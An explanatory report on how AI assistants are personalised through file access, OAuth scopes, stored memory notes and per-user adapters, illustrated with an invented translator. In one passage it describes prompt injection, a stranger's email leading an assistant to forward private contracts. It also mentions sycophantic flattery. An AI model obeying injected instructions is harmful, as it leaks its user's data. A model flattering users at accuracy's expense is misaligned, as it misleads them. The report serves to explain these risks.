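# Adapting a general AI model to one user: access to personal files, remembered preferences and training on personal data

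## What it means to adapt a general model to one person

Personalisation means making a general AI model's answers depend on information about one user. Millions of people share a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The information about the user is their *personal context*: the files, facts, constraints and habits that could change what a good answer is. An assistant can read that context in the user's files when a request calls for it, or keep notes for later use, or its makers can train a small set of extra weights on the user's data. These methods differ in accuracy, privacy and security, and in how hard it is to remove information later.

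Ana, an invented freelance translator, wants an assistant to help with her letters, invoices and dinner plans. Five facts about her could matter: her client contracts are in a folder, she has a nut allergy, she likes short emails, she has a deadline on Friday, and her mailbox holds a medical letter about her partner. A general model has none of this information, so if she asks it for a note to a client, it will write one that is polite but too long and doesn't mention her Friday deadline. The medical letter is easy to reach but very personal, and almost none of Ana's requests give the assistant a reason to use it.

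Consumer products of this sort are recent. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of saved memories with a small share of users in February 2024, and its later account, *Dreaming*, dates the launch to that April. Claude's memory reached business customers in September 2025 and individual subscribers on the paid Pro and Max plans in October, according to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams*. Google introduced Gemini Personal Intelligence, which reads from a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, in January 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*), so earlier descriptions of it may no longer hold.

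### Personalisation and personality

Personalising an assistant is different from giving it a personality, though discussions often confuse the two. In *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data protection, describes personality as the system's own character or voice, including its tone, its wordiness and sometimes a backstory, and personalisation as adaptation to the individual. One of FPF's examples is "Monday", a version of ChatGPT that talks like someone who dreads the start of the week. If Monday is equally sour to every user, it has a personality but is not personalised.

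A quick test for personalisation is whether the answer to the same request changes because a different user is asking. Short emails for Ana pass the test, even though brevity is a matter of style, because a fact about her is the reason they are short.

The two get mixed up in practice. FPF mentions a system that puts on an English accent because the user's internet address is in London. It also warns that intimate details about a user can make the faults of a personality worse. One such fault is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A sycophantic assistant with Ana's profile can flatter her about her own translations, while one without a profile can flatter her only in general terms.

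### What there is to change

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. Its *weights*, the numbers that training sets, determine those predictions. During training, the model predicts the continuation of a vast amount of existing text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make wrong predictions less likely. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), uses the industry term "foundation model" for a large, broadly trained model, which this report calls a general model. Once the developer puts the model into service, an ordinary conversation doesn't change its weights, so Ana and a plumber who has never met her use the same ones.

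The *input* is all the text the model receives for one answer. Besides the question, it usually includes the developer's standing instructions, any documents the system has attached, and the conversation so far. As Sampson and Bogen explain, a chat program adds the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new message out of the user's view, which is why a chatbot seems to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago.

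A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's answer towards this limit. Text outside the window can affect the answer only if training on it has already changed the model's weights.

So a developer who wants different answers for Ana has two things to work on, the input and the weights. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, put this in one line:

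$$M_i = \text{personalize}(M, P_i)$$

$M$ is the general model, $P_i$ is the profile of user $i$, and $M_i$ is the model adapted to that user. The profile is a set of structured or unstructured documents. In one of Salemi and Zamani's test tasks, it contains a person's old emails with their subject lines, and in another, a person's product reviews with their scores. The function *personalize* stands for any method of adapting the model, and they allow it to work in either of two ways.

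It can change the input. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $x$ for the request, and let $s$ be a rule that picks out the parts of the profile that bear on $x$:

$$M_i(x) = M_\theta\big(x,\ s(x, P_i)\big)$$

Everybody uses the same model, which receives Ana's request along with some of her text. The choice of text matters because a user's whole profile rarely fits in the model's input. Profiles in Salemi and Zamani's data averaged about 16 to 205 documents, depending on the task, but their model accepted only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they gave it four documents per request. Today's models accept far more text, but ten years of email is also far larger than those profiles.

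Or it can change the weights. Training on the profile produces a correction $\Delta_i$, and the request can then go in by itself:

$$M_i(x) = M_{\theta + \Delta_i}(x)$$

Deleting the profile has different effects in the two approaches. If personalisation works through the input, an empty $P_i$ leaves nothing to select, and Ana has the general model back from her next fresh conversation. If it works through the weights, the system has already computed the correction $\Delta_i$, so deleting the documents doesn't change it, and somebody has to remove $\Delta_i$ as well. A system can combine the two approaches, and Salemi and Zamani test that combination too.

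Their definition of a privacy violation is narrower than Ana would want. They count it as a violation if the model reveals one user's confidential information to another user, and they rule this out by using each person's data only for that person's model. That rule is sound, but Ana's own $M_i$ could still include a line from her partner's medical letter in an email to a client, without involving another user's model. FPF describes a very similar case, in which a system includes someone's health status in a message to a work colleague.

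### Three places for personal context

The formula takes the profile as given. In practice, the documents have to be stored somewhere between requests, and the input route splits in two depending on where. The model's weights are a third place to hold information about the user.

Personal context can stay in its *original source*. Ana's contracts remain in their folder, and she gives the assistant *scoped access*, which is permission to read named sources within stated limits until she revokes it. When a request comes in, *retrieval* searches the text and puts the best matches into the model's input. Woodward, who runs the Gemini app at Google, writes that when he needed his van's plate number at a tyre shop, Gemini found it in a picture in his photo library. He says Google does not train directly on that library, and that the picture was "referenced to deliver the reply". But the plate number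 also appears in the conversation, and Google trains on some prompts and responses after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. Reading from the source therefore usually still leaves some copies of personal data, though fewer than the other methods do.

Context can also come from *stored notes*, which these products call *memory*. The assistant's system writes these notes about the user, keeps them outside the original source and reuses them in later conversations. A background process or the model itself may write them, whether or not the user asks. The model's weights do not change when this happens, though people often suppose that the model has learned something. Sampson and Bogen compare long-term memory to a filing cabinet, and Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, likewise places it in files outside the model. If ChatGPT starts to keep Ana's emails short,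 the system has stored text to that effect and adds it to her later inputs. Because the note is a copy, it can remain after the original is deleted. OpenAI told users at the outset that deleting a chat does not erase the memories that came from it.

The last place is the *weights*. A *per-user adapter* is a small set of extra weights, trained on one user's data and added to an unchanged general model. It is the $\Delta_i$ in the formula. An adapter doesn't store a preference such as "short emails" as readable text. In May 2025 Sampson and Bogen wrote that developers mostly use such training for a whole field or group of customers, and they treated training on a single account more as a possibility than as common practice.

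Training an adapter for Ana is different from training a provider's next general model on customers' chats, which does not adapt the model to her. OpenAI reserves the right to use what people type, including memories, to improve its models for everyone unless they switch this off. Such training changes $M$ in the formula, and Ana's words then influence the answers other people get, so it is worth asking about when judging an assistant.

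These distinctions are slightly less clear in real systems. What Ana types into a single conversation is also personal context, and with memory off it may be used only in that conversation. Custom instructions, where a user describes herself and how she wants to be answered, work like notes she has written herself. In user modelling, which is harder to classify, a second AI model condenses a person's behaviour into a string of numbers stored outside the general model. Sampson and Bogen point out that it is hard to tell which traits such a string captures. The string is stored like a note, but nobody can read it, and it has some of the drawbacks of an adapter. Products also group different sources of personal context together. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the things ChatGPT can draw on. A switch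 labelled "memory" may therefore cover more or less than the notes.

Researchers often use "memorised" to describe text from a model's general training that the model can reproduce. A model that can recite a famous poem has memorised it in this sense, which has nothing to do with Ana. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses "parametric memory" for the broader knowledge in the weights, which arose as a side-effect of learning to predict text. A *memorised preference*, by contrast, is a statement about what the user likes, wants or needs that is present in the assistant's notes or in a per-user adapter.

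### Files, constraints and habits

Where to keep a piece of context depends a lot on what kind it is. OpenAI sorts preferences by how they steer an answer, into instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, such as an interest in local results from someone who lives near San Francisco. That is reasonable for a company that wants its model to follow them all. For someone deciding what an assistant should hold, it is more useful to sort context by the problems that would result if the assistant had it wrong.

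*Files* contain exact facts that can change. Ana can't write an invoice from a rough memory of the rate in a contract, and next year's contract may have a different one. Her deadline belongs in this category too, even if she only mentioned it in passing, because it is a precise fact that soon goes out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which goes out of date because "eventually, Sunday arrives." Its newer system revises such notes as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip the user took in July. But this doesn't help if Ana's client moves the deadline to Thursday in an email that the assistant never reads.

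A *constraint* is a fact about the user that can cause harm if the assistant gets it wrong. If the assistant forgets that Ana likes short emails, she spends a minute cutting one down, but if it forgets her nut allergy while planning a dinner, she may end up in hospital. OpenAI's grouping hides this difference by putting likings and constraints in the same class. Default settings can hide it too. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since 25 August 2026 Claude's memory has left out health and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting for them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example close to Ana's: once the setting is on, Claude will take a gluten allergy into account in weekly meal plans. There is a good privacy argument for leaving these topics out by default. But with the setting off, Claude could remember Ana's email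 style and not her allergy, and she might well assume that it remembered both.

*Habits* are patterns that the system infers from repetition, and the inference can be wrong even when every observation is correct. Woodward gives an example that Google knows Gemini may get wrong. Hundreds of photos show a man at a golf course, so the assistant concludes that he loves golf, when he is actually there because he loves his son, who plays. Similarly, the assistant can trust that Ana likes short emails if she has said so, but if it has only counted the words in her sent mail, the pattern may just reflect a busy month or the way she writes to one impatient client.

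*Over-personalisation* is the use of personal context in an answer where it is irrelevant, unwanted or misleading, even if the context is correct. Google uses the term more narrowly, for cases where its model connects unrelated topics. If Ana asks an assistant to translate a restaurant menu and it leaves out the walnut tart because its input mentions her allergy, the translation is wrong even though the allergy is real.

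Her partner's letter counts as a file in this classification, exact and easy to find, but the person it concerns hasn't given the assistant permission to read it. With one tap, Ana can give the assistant access to her whole mailbox, including the letter, her invoices and anything a stranger sends her. A stranger's email can ask the assistant to forward the contracts, and the assistant may do so as if Ana had asked. Placing text in material the assistant reads so that it treats the text as an instruction is called *prompt injection*.

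## Giving the assistant access to chosen files

Ana wants to know when her contract with a client called Keller lets her raise her rate. The answer is in one clause of one file, and an assistant can read it without having stored anything about her beforehand. The permission she grants determines what the assistant may read. For each request, retrieval selects a few passages from that material, and the model reads only those. A permission might cover 20,000 emails when only three are needed for the answer.

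### Choosing the sources and granting permission

The contracts folder is enough for this question. Her mailbox might also contain something useful, such as an email in which Keller agreed to a higher rate, but it contains her partner's medical letter as well. It makes sense to start with the folder and add the mailbox only if the answers are incomplete.

Most large online services handle these permissions through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give another program access to her data without sharing her password. As Google explains in its guide for developers, the assistant asks for one or more *scopes*, each of which covers certain data and certain operations on it. Ana logs in, sees the request, and grants or refuses it. If she grants at least one scope, Google sends the assistant an access token, a string of characters that the assistant must present whenever it fetches data. A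 token that covers only her calendar can't be used to read her contacts.

Permission to read is separate from permission to write. Google's *The following scopes are categorised as "restricted"* lists different Gmail scopes for reading messages, reading only their metadata (sender, date and so on), changing them and composing them. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT needs read access to preview a Google Drive file and write access to update it. The assistant needs only read access to answer Ana's question. If she also lets it send mail, it could misread a clause and email Keller the wrong rate.

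Scopes also differ in how much they cover. With Google's Picker, a window for selecting Drive files, Ana can give the assistant access to the Keller contract alone, while a full Drive scope covers all her Drive files. None of the Gmail scopes on Google's list is limited to one folder or one sender, so an assistant with permission to read her mail can also read the medical letter. To limit ChatGPT to her contracts folder in Drive, Ana could share the folder with a second Google account and connect that one, since ChatGPT can reach only what the connected account has access to.

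The assistant's access may also last longer than Ana needs. Access tokens expire, but the assistant can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving Ana. Watson (2026), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a draft addition to the standard, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Many services now issue shorter-lived ones, partly because some data is too sensitive for indefinite access. Unless Ana's service is one of them, the permission she grants for one question in October may still work the following spring.

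The usual guide to all these choices is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Google tells developers to pick "the most narrowly focused scope possible" and to ask for it when it's needed. A calendar app, for example, should wait until the user presses "Add to Calendar". Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to ask for broad Drive access if their app only handles specific files. These rules work well for a calendar app but restrict a general assistant much less, because its developer can argue that almost any file might matter to some future question. So it is mostly up to Ana to limit the assistant's access, since she knows which questions she means to ask.

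### Preparing the text

Next the system makes the text searchable. It splits long documents into passages, so a search can find clause 8 of a contract without returning the other twelve pages. It then builds an *index*, a structure that lets it quickly compare a query with every passage.

The format in which the assistant stores each item affects how well it finds information and answers questions. In *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,038 questions about roughly four years of real personal data, containing 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos. They stored the same information first as ordinary sentences and then under fixed headings such as time, place and people or things involved. Switching from sentences to headings increased the share of needed items that a standard retrieval system placed among its first ten results from 61.8% to 68.7%, and raised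 its score for correct answers from 42 to 51 out of 100. More elaborate preparation didn't help in the same way. One system they tested uses a language model to link related items into a network. When they removed the links, it did slightly better and took under two hours to prepare the data instead of more than twelve.

An index also makes reading from the source more like keeping a copy. To index Ana's mailbox, the system has to process every message, including the medical letter, even if no request ever involves it. Google requires developers who store data from its most sensitive scopes on their servers to undergo a security assessment. An assistant can avoid building its own index by using the mail or file service's own search, but its answers then depend on how good that search is.

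### From the request to the answer

Salemi and Zamani write the whole path from a request to a personalised answer as

$$y = M\big(\phi_p(x,\ R(\phi_q(x), k))\big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The request is $x$, here "When does my contract with Keller let me raise my rate?" The function $\phi_q$ turns it into a search query, perhaps "Keller contract rate increase". The retriever $R$ searches the user's profile with that query and returns the $k$ best matches. Then $\phi_p$ combines those matches with the original request into one text. The general model $M$ takes this text as its input and produces the answer $y$. Because only the input changes, the method works even with a model whose weights the developer can't access. The profile isn't written in the formula because $R$ always searches it. The user's permission determines what the profile contains, and $R$ selects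 which parts of it reach the model.

In Salemi and Zamani's experiments, $\phi_q$ only dropped the fixed wording of the task and used the rest as the query. Many systems instead ask a language model to rewrite the query, which doesn't always help. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions about emails from Enron, the American energy company whose staff mail a regulator published in 2003. When the system searched by matching words, rewriting left the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, at about 81% and lowered that of a small Llama model from 72% to 66%.

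The retriever can compare words or meanings. BM25, a widely used method of the first kind, looks for words that the query and the passage share and gives rare words more weight. *Dense retrieval* converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and a model trained for the purpose gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system that Mei and colleagues use by default scores each passage $d$ against the query $q$ with the inner product of their lists:

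$$\text{score}(q, d) = v(q) \cdot v(d)$$

Here $v(q)$ and $v(d)$ are the two embeddings. The system multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results, and keeps the $k$ passages with the highest totals. This lets a query about raising a rate match a clause headed "Adjustment of fees", even though they share no important words.

Suppose the search of Ana's folder finds these three passages. The texts and scores are invented.

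| Passage | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| Keller contract, signed February 2026, clause 8: the translator may increase fees on 1 January of each year, with 60 days' written notice | 0.83 |
| Keller contract, signed March 2024, clause 8: fees stay fixed for 24 months | 0.79 |
| Invoice to Keller, June 2026: 9,400 words at €0.12 a word | 0.46 |

With $k = 2$, the two contracts go into the model's input and the invoice stays out. If $\phi_p$ includes the file names and dates, the model can tell which contract is in force. It can then answer that Ana may raise her rate on 1 January 2027 if she writes to Keller by 2 November, and cite clause 8 of the February 2026 contract. The citation is worth requiring because Ana can open the file and check, but it only identifies the source of the passage, and the model can still cite the right clause and miscount the 60 days.

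The scores measure only how close each text is to the query, so they don't indicate which contract is current. The old contract is close because it deals with the same matter.

Neither kind of search is always better. In Ryan and colleagues' test, BM25 placed the right email among its first five results for 87.5% of questions, compared with 54.1% for ColBERT, a method based on embeddings. But a language model had written the questions to be specific enough to single out one email from ten similar ones, so they contained many names and other distinctive words, which suits BM25. People often ask vaguer questions about their own files. Salemi and Zamani also tested a system that chooses a retrieval method separately for each request. When a model wrote subject lines for a person's emails, their overlap with the real subject lines was 0.335 without retrieval, 0.412 with BM25 and 0.433 with the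 system that chose. Giving the model the user's most recent emails scored 0.403, nearly as high as BM25.

### Why the system can't just read everything

Ten years of steady correspondence might leave Ana with 20,000 emails. The median email in Ryan and colleagues' collection has 1,664 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, so her mailbox comes to

$$20{,}000 \times 400 = 8{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

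That is eight times the capacity of a one-million-token context window, not counting any contracts or photos she adds. Ten retrieved passages of the same length take up 4,000 tokens.

Even when all the files fit in the model's input, selecting the relevant parts can give better answers. Ryan and colleagues put 1,000 short facts from the emails, written as questions and answers, into the input of a small Llama model, and it answered 79% of rephrased questions correctly. It answered 89% correctly when a retriever first picked out the 100 most relevant facts. With only 100 facts in total, the gap was smaller, at 91% without the retriever and 95% with it. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably handle long inputs better, so the gap may not be the same size for them. A long input also costs more to process, and Ana would pay for it again with every question.

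### Gemini and past chats in Claude

Google's Personal Intelligence follows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a separate "engine" between the Gemini model and the user's data. The connections are off by default, and the user chooses which services to link. When a request seems to need personal information, the model makes *tool calls*, requests for another program to do something and return the result. The engine finds matching items using dense retrieval and other methods, and the results go into the model's input.

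Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at its launch, had a context window of one million tokens, and Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos often exceed this "by orders of magnitude". Google therefore uses what he calls *context packing*, which picks out suitable pieces of information and synthesises them into the model's working memory. In Salemi and Zamani's formula, $R$ and $\phi_p$ perform this task. The word "synthesise" suggests that the system may condense what it finds, in which case the model may receive a summary of an email instead of the email.

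In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on her next trip. The model looks for the trip in her recent emails and for past restaurant reservations that show what she likes. It can also draw on photos, earlier chats, searches and YouTube history. It therefore runs several searches, whereas the formula has only one. It is unclear whether the extra searches help. Mei and colleagues compared two versions of the same system, one of which could rewrite its query and search again when the evidence seemed insufficient. That version scored 43.5 on their ordinary questions, against 41.5 for the other, and did no better on the hard ones. Venkatachary's paper is good evidence of how Google's system works, but very little evidence of how well it works, because it gives no figures on how often the engine finds the right items.

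Whether an assistant reads a file it has access to also affects training. According to Venkatachary, Google does not train directly on the inbox, but it does train on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to answer the prompts. Text from an email can therefore be used for training if Gemini has quoted it to answer a request, unlike text from an email that no request has involved.

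Claude's search of past chats retrieves from a narrower source, the user's own earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users on paid plans can ask what they discussed before, and Claude looks it up. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so Ana can see when it happens. Citations in the answer link to the original chats, and she can delete a chat from there. Unlike Google's connections, the search is on by default, though users can turn it off in the settings. This default is easier to defend for a user's own conversations with Claude than for a mailbox full of other people's messages, but a user who has never opened the settings may still not expect it.

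Claude can't search across the boundaries of projects, which are separate workspaces. From an ordinary chat, it can search only chats outside projects, and within a project it can search only that project's chats. If Ana discussed Keller's contract in a project called "Clients" and asks about it elsewhere, Claude won't find the discussion. This limit keeps one client's affairs separate from another's, but when a search finds nothing, the reason may only be that she asked in the wrong place. Claude also can't search incognito chats, which it doesn't save to the chat history.

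### Missed passages, old files and permissions that are too broad

The most common failure is probably that the search misses a passage the model needs. Across most of the set-ups that Mei and colleagues tried, the first ten results contained between 62% and 75% of the items needed for an answer. On a harder set of questions, which needed six items on average, they contained between 34% and 38% in the main comparison. Better models don't remove the problem, because a model can't use a passage it never receives. When Mei and colleagues supplied the right items directly, GPT-5 scored 85 on the ordinary questions and 75 on the hard ones, so some errors come from the model, but a large share come from the search. A model can sometimes answer correctly even when the search misses the right passage. In Ryan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 75% of questions correctly using ColBERT's search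 results, although ColBERT had found the right email for only 54%. The models could answer fewer than 5% without any emails, so other emails must often have contained the same fact.

Ana can notice that the search missed a clause if the answer has no citation or only describes what translation contracts usually allow. "I couldn't find a clause on this" means only that the search didn't return one. She can ask again and name the file. Answers to questions that call for a complete list deserve the most suspicion. If she asks which of her fourteen contracts allow an increase in January and the system retrieves ten passages, at least four contracts will be missing from the model's input, and the answer may still look complete. The best check is to count the contracts it covers. Venkatachary acknowledges the same weakness in Gemini, which may have information on only a fraction of last month's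 activities when a user asks for a summary.

An outdated file is harder to catch, because the answer comes with a genuine citation. If the 2024 contract had scored 0.84 and the system had retrieved only one passage, Ana would have read that her fees were fixed, with a link to the clause. Retrieving both versions helps only if the model then prefers the right one. One of Mei and colleagues' questions asks for the total cost of a person's hotel stays, where the booking emails and the final invoices give different amounts and the invoices should take precedence. Even leading models consistently failed questions of this kind when given all the right documents. So Ana should check the date of the cited file as well as the clause, and ask whether there is a later version. Moving expired contracts out of the folder is more reliable than either check, because the assistant can't retrieve files it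 isn't allowed to read. None of these steps would reveal a new date that Keller had agreed to by phone.

The assistant's answers usually don't reveal that it has access to more than the task needs. It can answer the contract question correctly while also having access to the medical letter, and Ana will find out only if she looks at the consent screen or the list of connected apps, or if a citation points to a source she had forgotten. It helps to go through that list and check which recent request needed each entry. Narrowing access protects privacy and reduces the risk from prompt injection, and it may also improve accuracy. Salemi and Zamani found that retrieval tended to help less as a user's profile grew, probably because more documents compete with the right one. They measured only whether each user's results got better or worse, not by how much, so their finding gives little information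 about the size of the effect.

When Ana has her answer, she can revoke the permission. OpenAI states that after a user disconnects Google Drive, ChatGPT can no longer access files through that connection. If she has set up a task that reacts to new emails, disconnecting Gmail stops it from monitoring the mailbox. But her earlier conversations remain, including any passages quoted in them, so if the assistant told her about clause 8 in October, the clause is still in that chat. Saved memories also remain, and these may draw on connected files if ChatGPT's memory is on.

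## Letting the assistant keep notes about the user

Ana has typed "I like short emails" in a chat, probably more than once, but the sentence isn't in any of her files. If the assistant could only read her folders, she would have to type it again. With memory, the assistant saves the preference as a note and adds the note to later inputs.

The notes have to be far shorter than the conversations they come from. Suppose Ana has had 500 chats averaging 3,000 tokens each, and the system condenses them into a profile of 1,500 tokens:

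$$\frac{500 \times 3{,}000}{1{,}500} = \frac{1{,}500{,}000}{1{,}500} = 1{,}000$$

The profile is a thousandth the length of the chats it summarizes. That leaves room for an average of three tokens per chat, or about two words, so in practice most chats add nothing to it. A memory system also has to select what to keep before anyone knows what Ana will ask. Retrieval from files leaves out most of the text too, but it selects passages after she asks her question, so a different question can bring up a different passage.

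### From a remark to a later answer

On Monday 5 October, Ana asks the assistant for an email telling Keller when his translation will arrive. It drafts four paragraphs, and she replies, "Too long. I like short emails, and he only needs to know it's coming Friday."

Assistants differ in when they save a note. ChatGPT's first memory system wrote notes only during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", according to OpenAI, so it might have ignored this remark. Claude now saves notes by itself while the user chats, and ChatGPT's newer system goes through past chats in the background. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving during the chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

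A language model then extracts short statements from the text. Good notes from Ana's remark would be "Prefers short emails" and "Keller translation due Friday 9 October 2026". The model has to work out the date, because "Friday" will mean a different day next week. It also has to decide how widely the preference applies. It could easily write "Prefers brief answers", even though Ana's preference was only about emails.

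Next the system stores the statement and reconciles it with its existing notes. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three research systems that keep each note as text together with its embedding and use a language model to add, update and delete notes. If Ana mentions on Wednesday that Keller has given her until Tuesday, the system should replace 9 October with 13 October. If it adds a second note instead, a later input may contain both deadlines.

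The store of notes may also fill up. In and colleagues limited each user to 200 notes and, in addition to each system's own deletions, applied a rule that removes the oldest notes first. This rule suits deadlines, but it would be dangerous for Ana if she mentioned her nut allergy only once, in her first week.

When a new conversation starts, the system selects the notes to use. It can add a short profile to every chat, as Claude's older memory did with a summary updated every 24 hours. It has to search a longer collection, much as it searches files. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT doesn't search the user's history for every response, but looks for context when this is likely to improve the answer. The system then puts the selected text into the model's input. It can also use a note to write a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants.

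In November, Ana asks for an email to a new client and gets a short one, as she wanted. Then she asks what the liability clause in the client's contract means. If the assistant recorded her October remark as "Prefers short emails", the note won't affect this answer, but if it recorded "Prefers brief answers", she may get two sentences that leave out the limit on damages. This would look like an ordinary short answer, so Ana would have little reason to suspect that her earlier remark caused it.

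### Notes the user asked for and notes the system inferred

Ana could have avoided the problem by typing "Remember that I like my emails short." The system might still paraphrase her badly, but it wouldn't have to infer whether she wanted a note or what the note was about. An inferred note depends on the system's reading of text that Ana wrote for another purpose.

Translators' chats are especially easy to misread. If Ana spends a week translating a leaflet for a dialysis clinic, many of her questions will be about kidney failure. As with the golf photos, a careless system could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate observations and note that she is a patient. Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, an Austrian newspaper's guide to what ChatGPT knows about its users, gives similar examples from the technology magazine t3n. Someone who looks up repair instructions for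 a week is taken for a handyman, and someone who searches for places near a holiday destination may appear to live there.

OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system revises what is useful. It advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, so Ana's allergy should be saved that way. Her interest in kidney failure should fade when the job is done, and it may do so if the system keeps revising what it infers from her chats.

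Requested notes can become outdated because nobody revises them. Thurrott (2026) quotes an OpenAI help page on how old saved memories could contradict each other, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both were true when the user said them. A system that synthesises its notes can combine the two into one current note, but it can also reword or drop a sentence the user wanted kept verbatim.

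In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user objects that the new summary has been "really disruptive". They had used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of fixed rules for how ChatGPT should behave. Custom instructions are now probably the better place for such rules, since the background process doesn't replace them. ChatGPT also lets some users switch back to the older list of saved memories.

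### ChatGPT's three memory systems

OpenAI's own history of the feature follows this shift from requested to inferred notes. The saved memories of 2024 were a list, and OpenAI now compares using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI promised somewhat more when it first announced the feature. In one of its examples, a kindergarten teacher with 25 students prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and ChatGPT takes this into account when helping with lesson plans.

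In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called *dreaming*. It reads many conversations and combines what it finds into notes, so users no longer have to ask for each one. It can pick up a preference that Ana reveals only in passing, like the one in her complaint about the long draft. This first version ran alongside saved memories, and OpenAI admits it was never good enough to work alone.

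Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released in June 2026, uses the background process to build the whole memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes what users see as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of separate facts. The release began with paying users in the United States and has since reached other countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. Computing costs had held the feature back, and OpenAI writes that it cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five.

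OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on three aims. The first is to carry useful facts forward from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT has to recall the user's camera, housing and flashes to recommend a part that fits. The second aim is to follow preferences and constraints, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian without needing a reminder. The third is to stay current, which OpenAI tests with requests whose right answer changes over time.

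The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) report the results, and their figures agree where they overlap. All the figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

| Aim | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories and first dreaming (2025) | Dreaming V3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
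| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, and a system that reads all of a user's chats plausibly recalls more than one that saves notes only when the user says "remember". But even the newest system fails about one in six tests on facts and more than one in four on preferences, so it is safer for Ana to mention her nut allergy when she asks for help planning a dinner.

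The tests also don't seem to measure whether a model brings up remembered facts when they're irrelevant. In the test of recall, as OpenAI describes it, each prompt requires a fact about the user, and the model scores by using that fact correctly. A system that mentioned Ana's allergy in every second answer could still do well. Detecting that fault would take requests for which the right response uses nothing from memory, and none of OpenAI's three aims covers such requests.

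Dreaming improves on a list most clearly in how it handles facts that expire. With stale notes, a user who had once asked for dinner "tonight" in Singapore could return home to California, ask for take-out that was still open, and get a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. Once dreaming has updated the note about the trip, ChatGPT searches near the user's home again. The same process should change the note about Ana's deadline from "due on 9 October" to "delivered in October" once the date has passed. But the calendar shows only that the deadline has passed, so if she was late, the revised note will be wrong unless she mentions it in a chat.

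Users can inspect the result on a *memory summary* page. They can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. The "Don't mention this again" command makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place.

The summary is incomplete, which limits its use for checking. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that the page doesn't show individually. So the dialysis mistake could still affect an answer even if it is missing from Ana's summary. Under some answers, ChatGPT lists sources it drew on, such as a past chat or a saved memory. Ana can open these sources, but the list may also be incomplete. She can also test the memory by asking for a dinner menu in a new chat, without mentioning nuts, and seeing what ChatGPT suggests.

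### What Claude saves and what it refuses to save

Claude's notes are easier to check one by one. Since August 2026, Claude has stored them as short files, each on one topic, and the user can open, edit or delete any of them. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects a company's old name in one file, and every later conversation has the new one. Ana could look for a file about her emails, find "Prefers brief answers" and change it to "Prefers short emails" before it does any harm.

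The system adds to these files during the chat, so if Ana mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in her next conversation. With the daily summary, she might have had to wait until the next day. She can also tell Claude to remember something, or turn memory off for a single chat before she sends the first message. Turning memory off would make sense for the dialysis leaflet, since that chat will contain a lot about illness but almost nothing about her.

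By default, Claude saves what Anthropic calls everyday context: the user's role and projects, how she likes to communicate, and the people and places in her work and life. Ana's partner and Keller can therefore appear in the notes without having any say in it. Each project also has its own memory.

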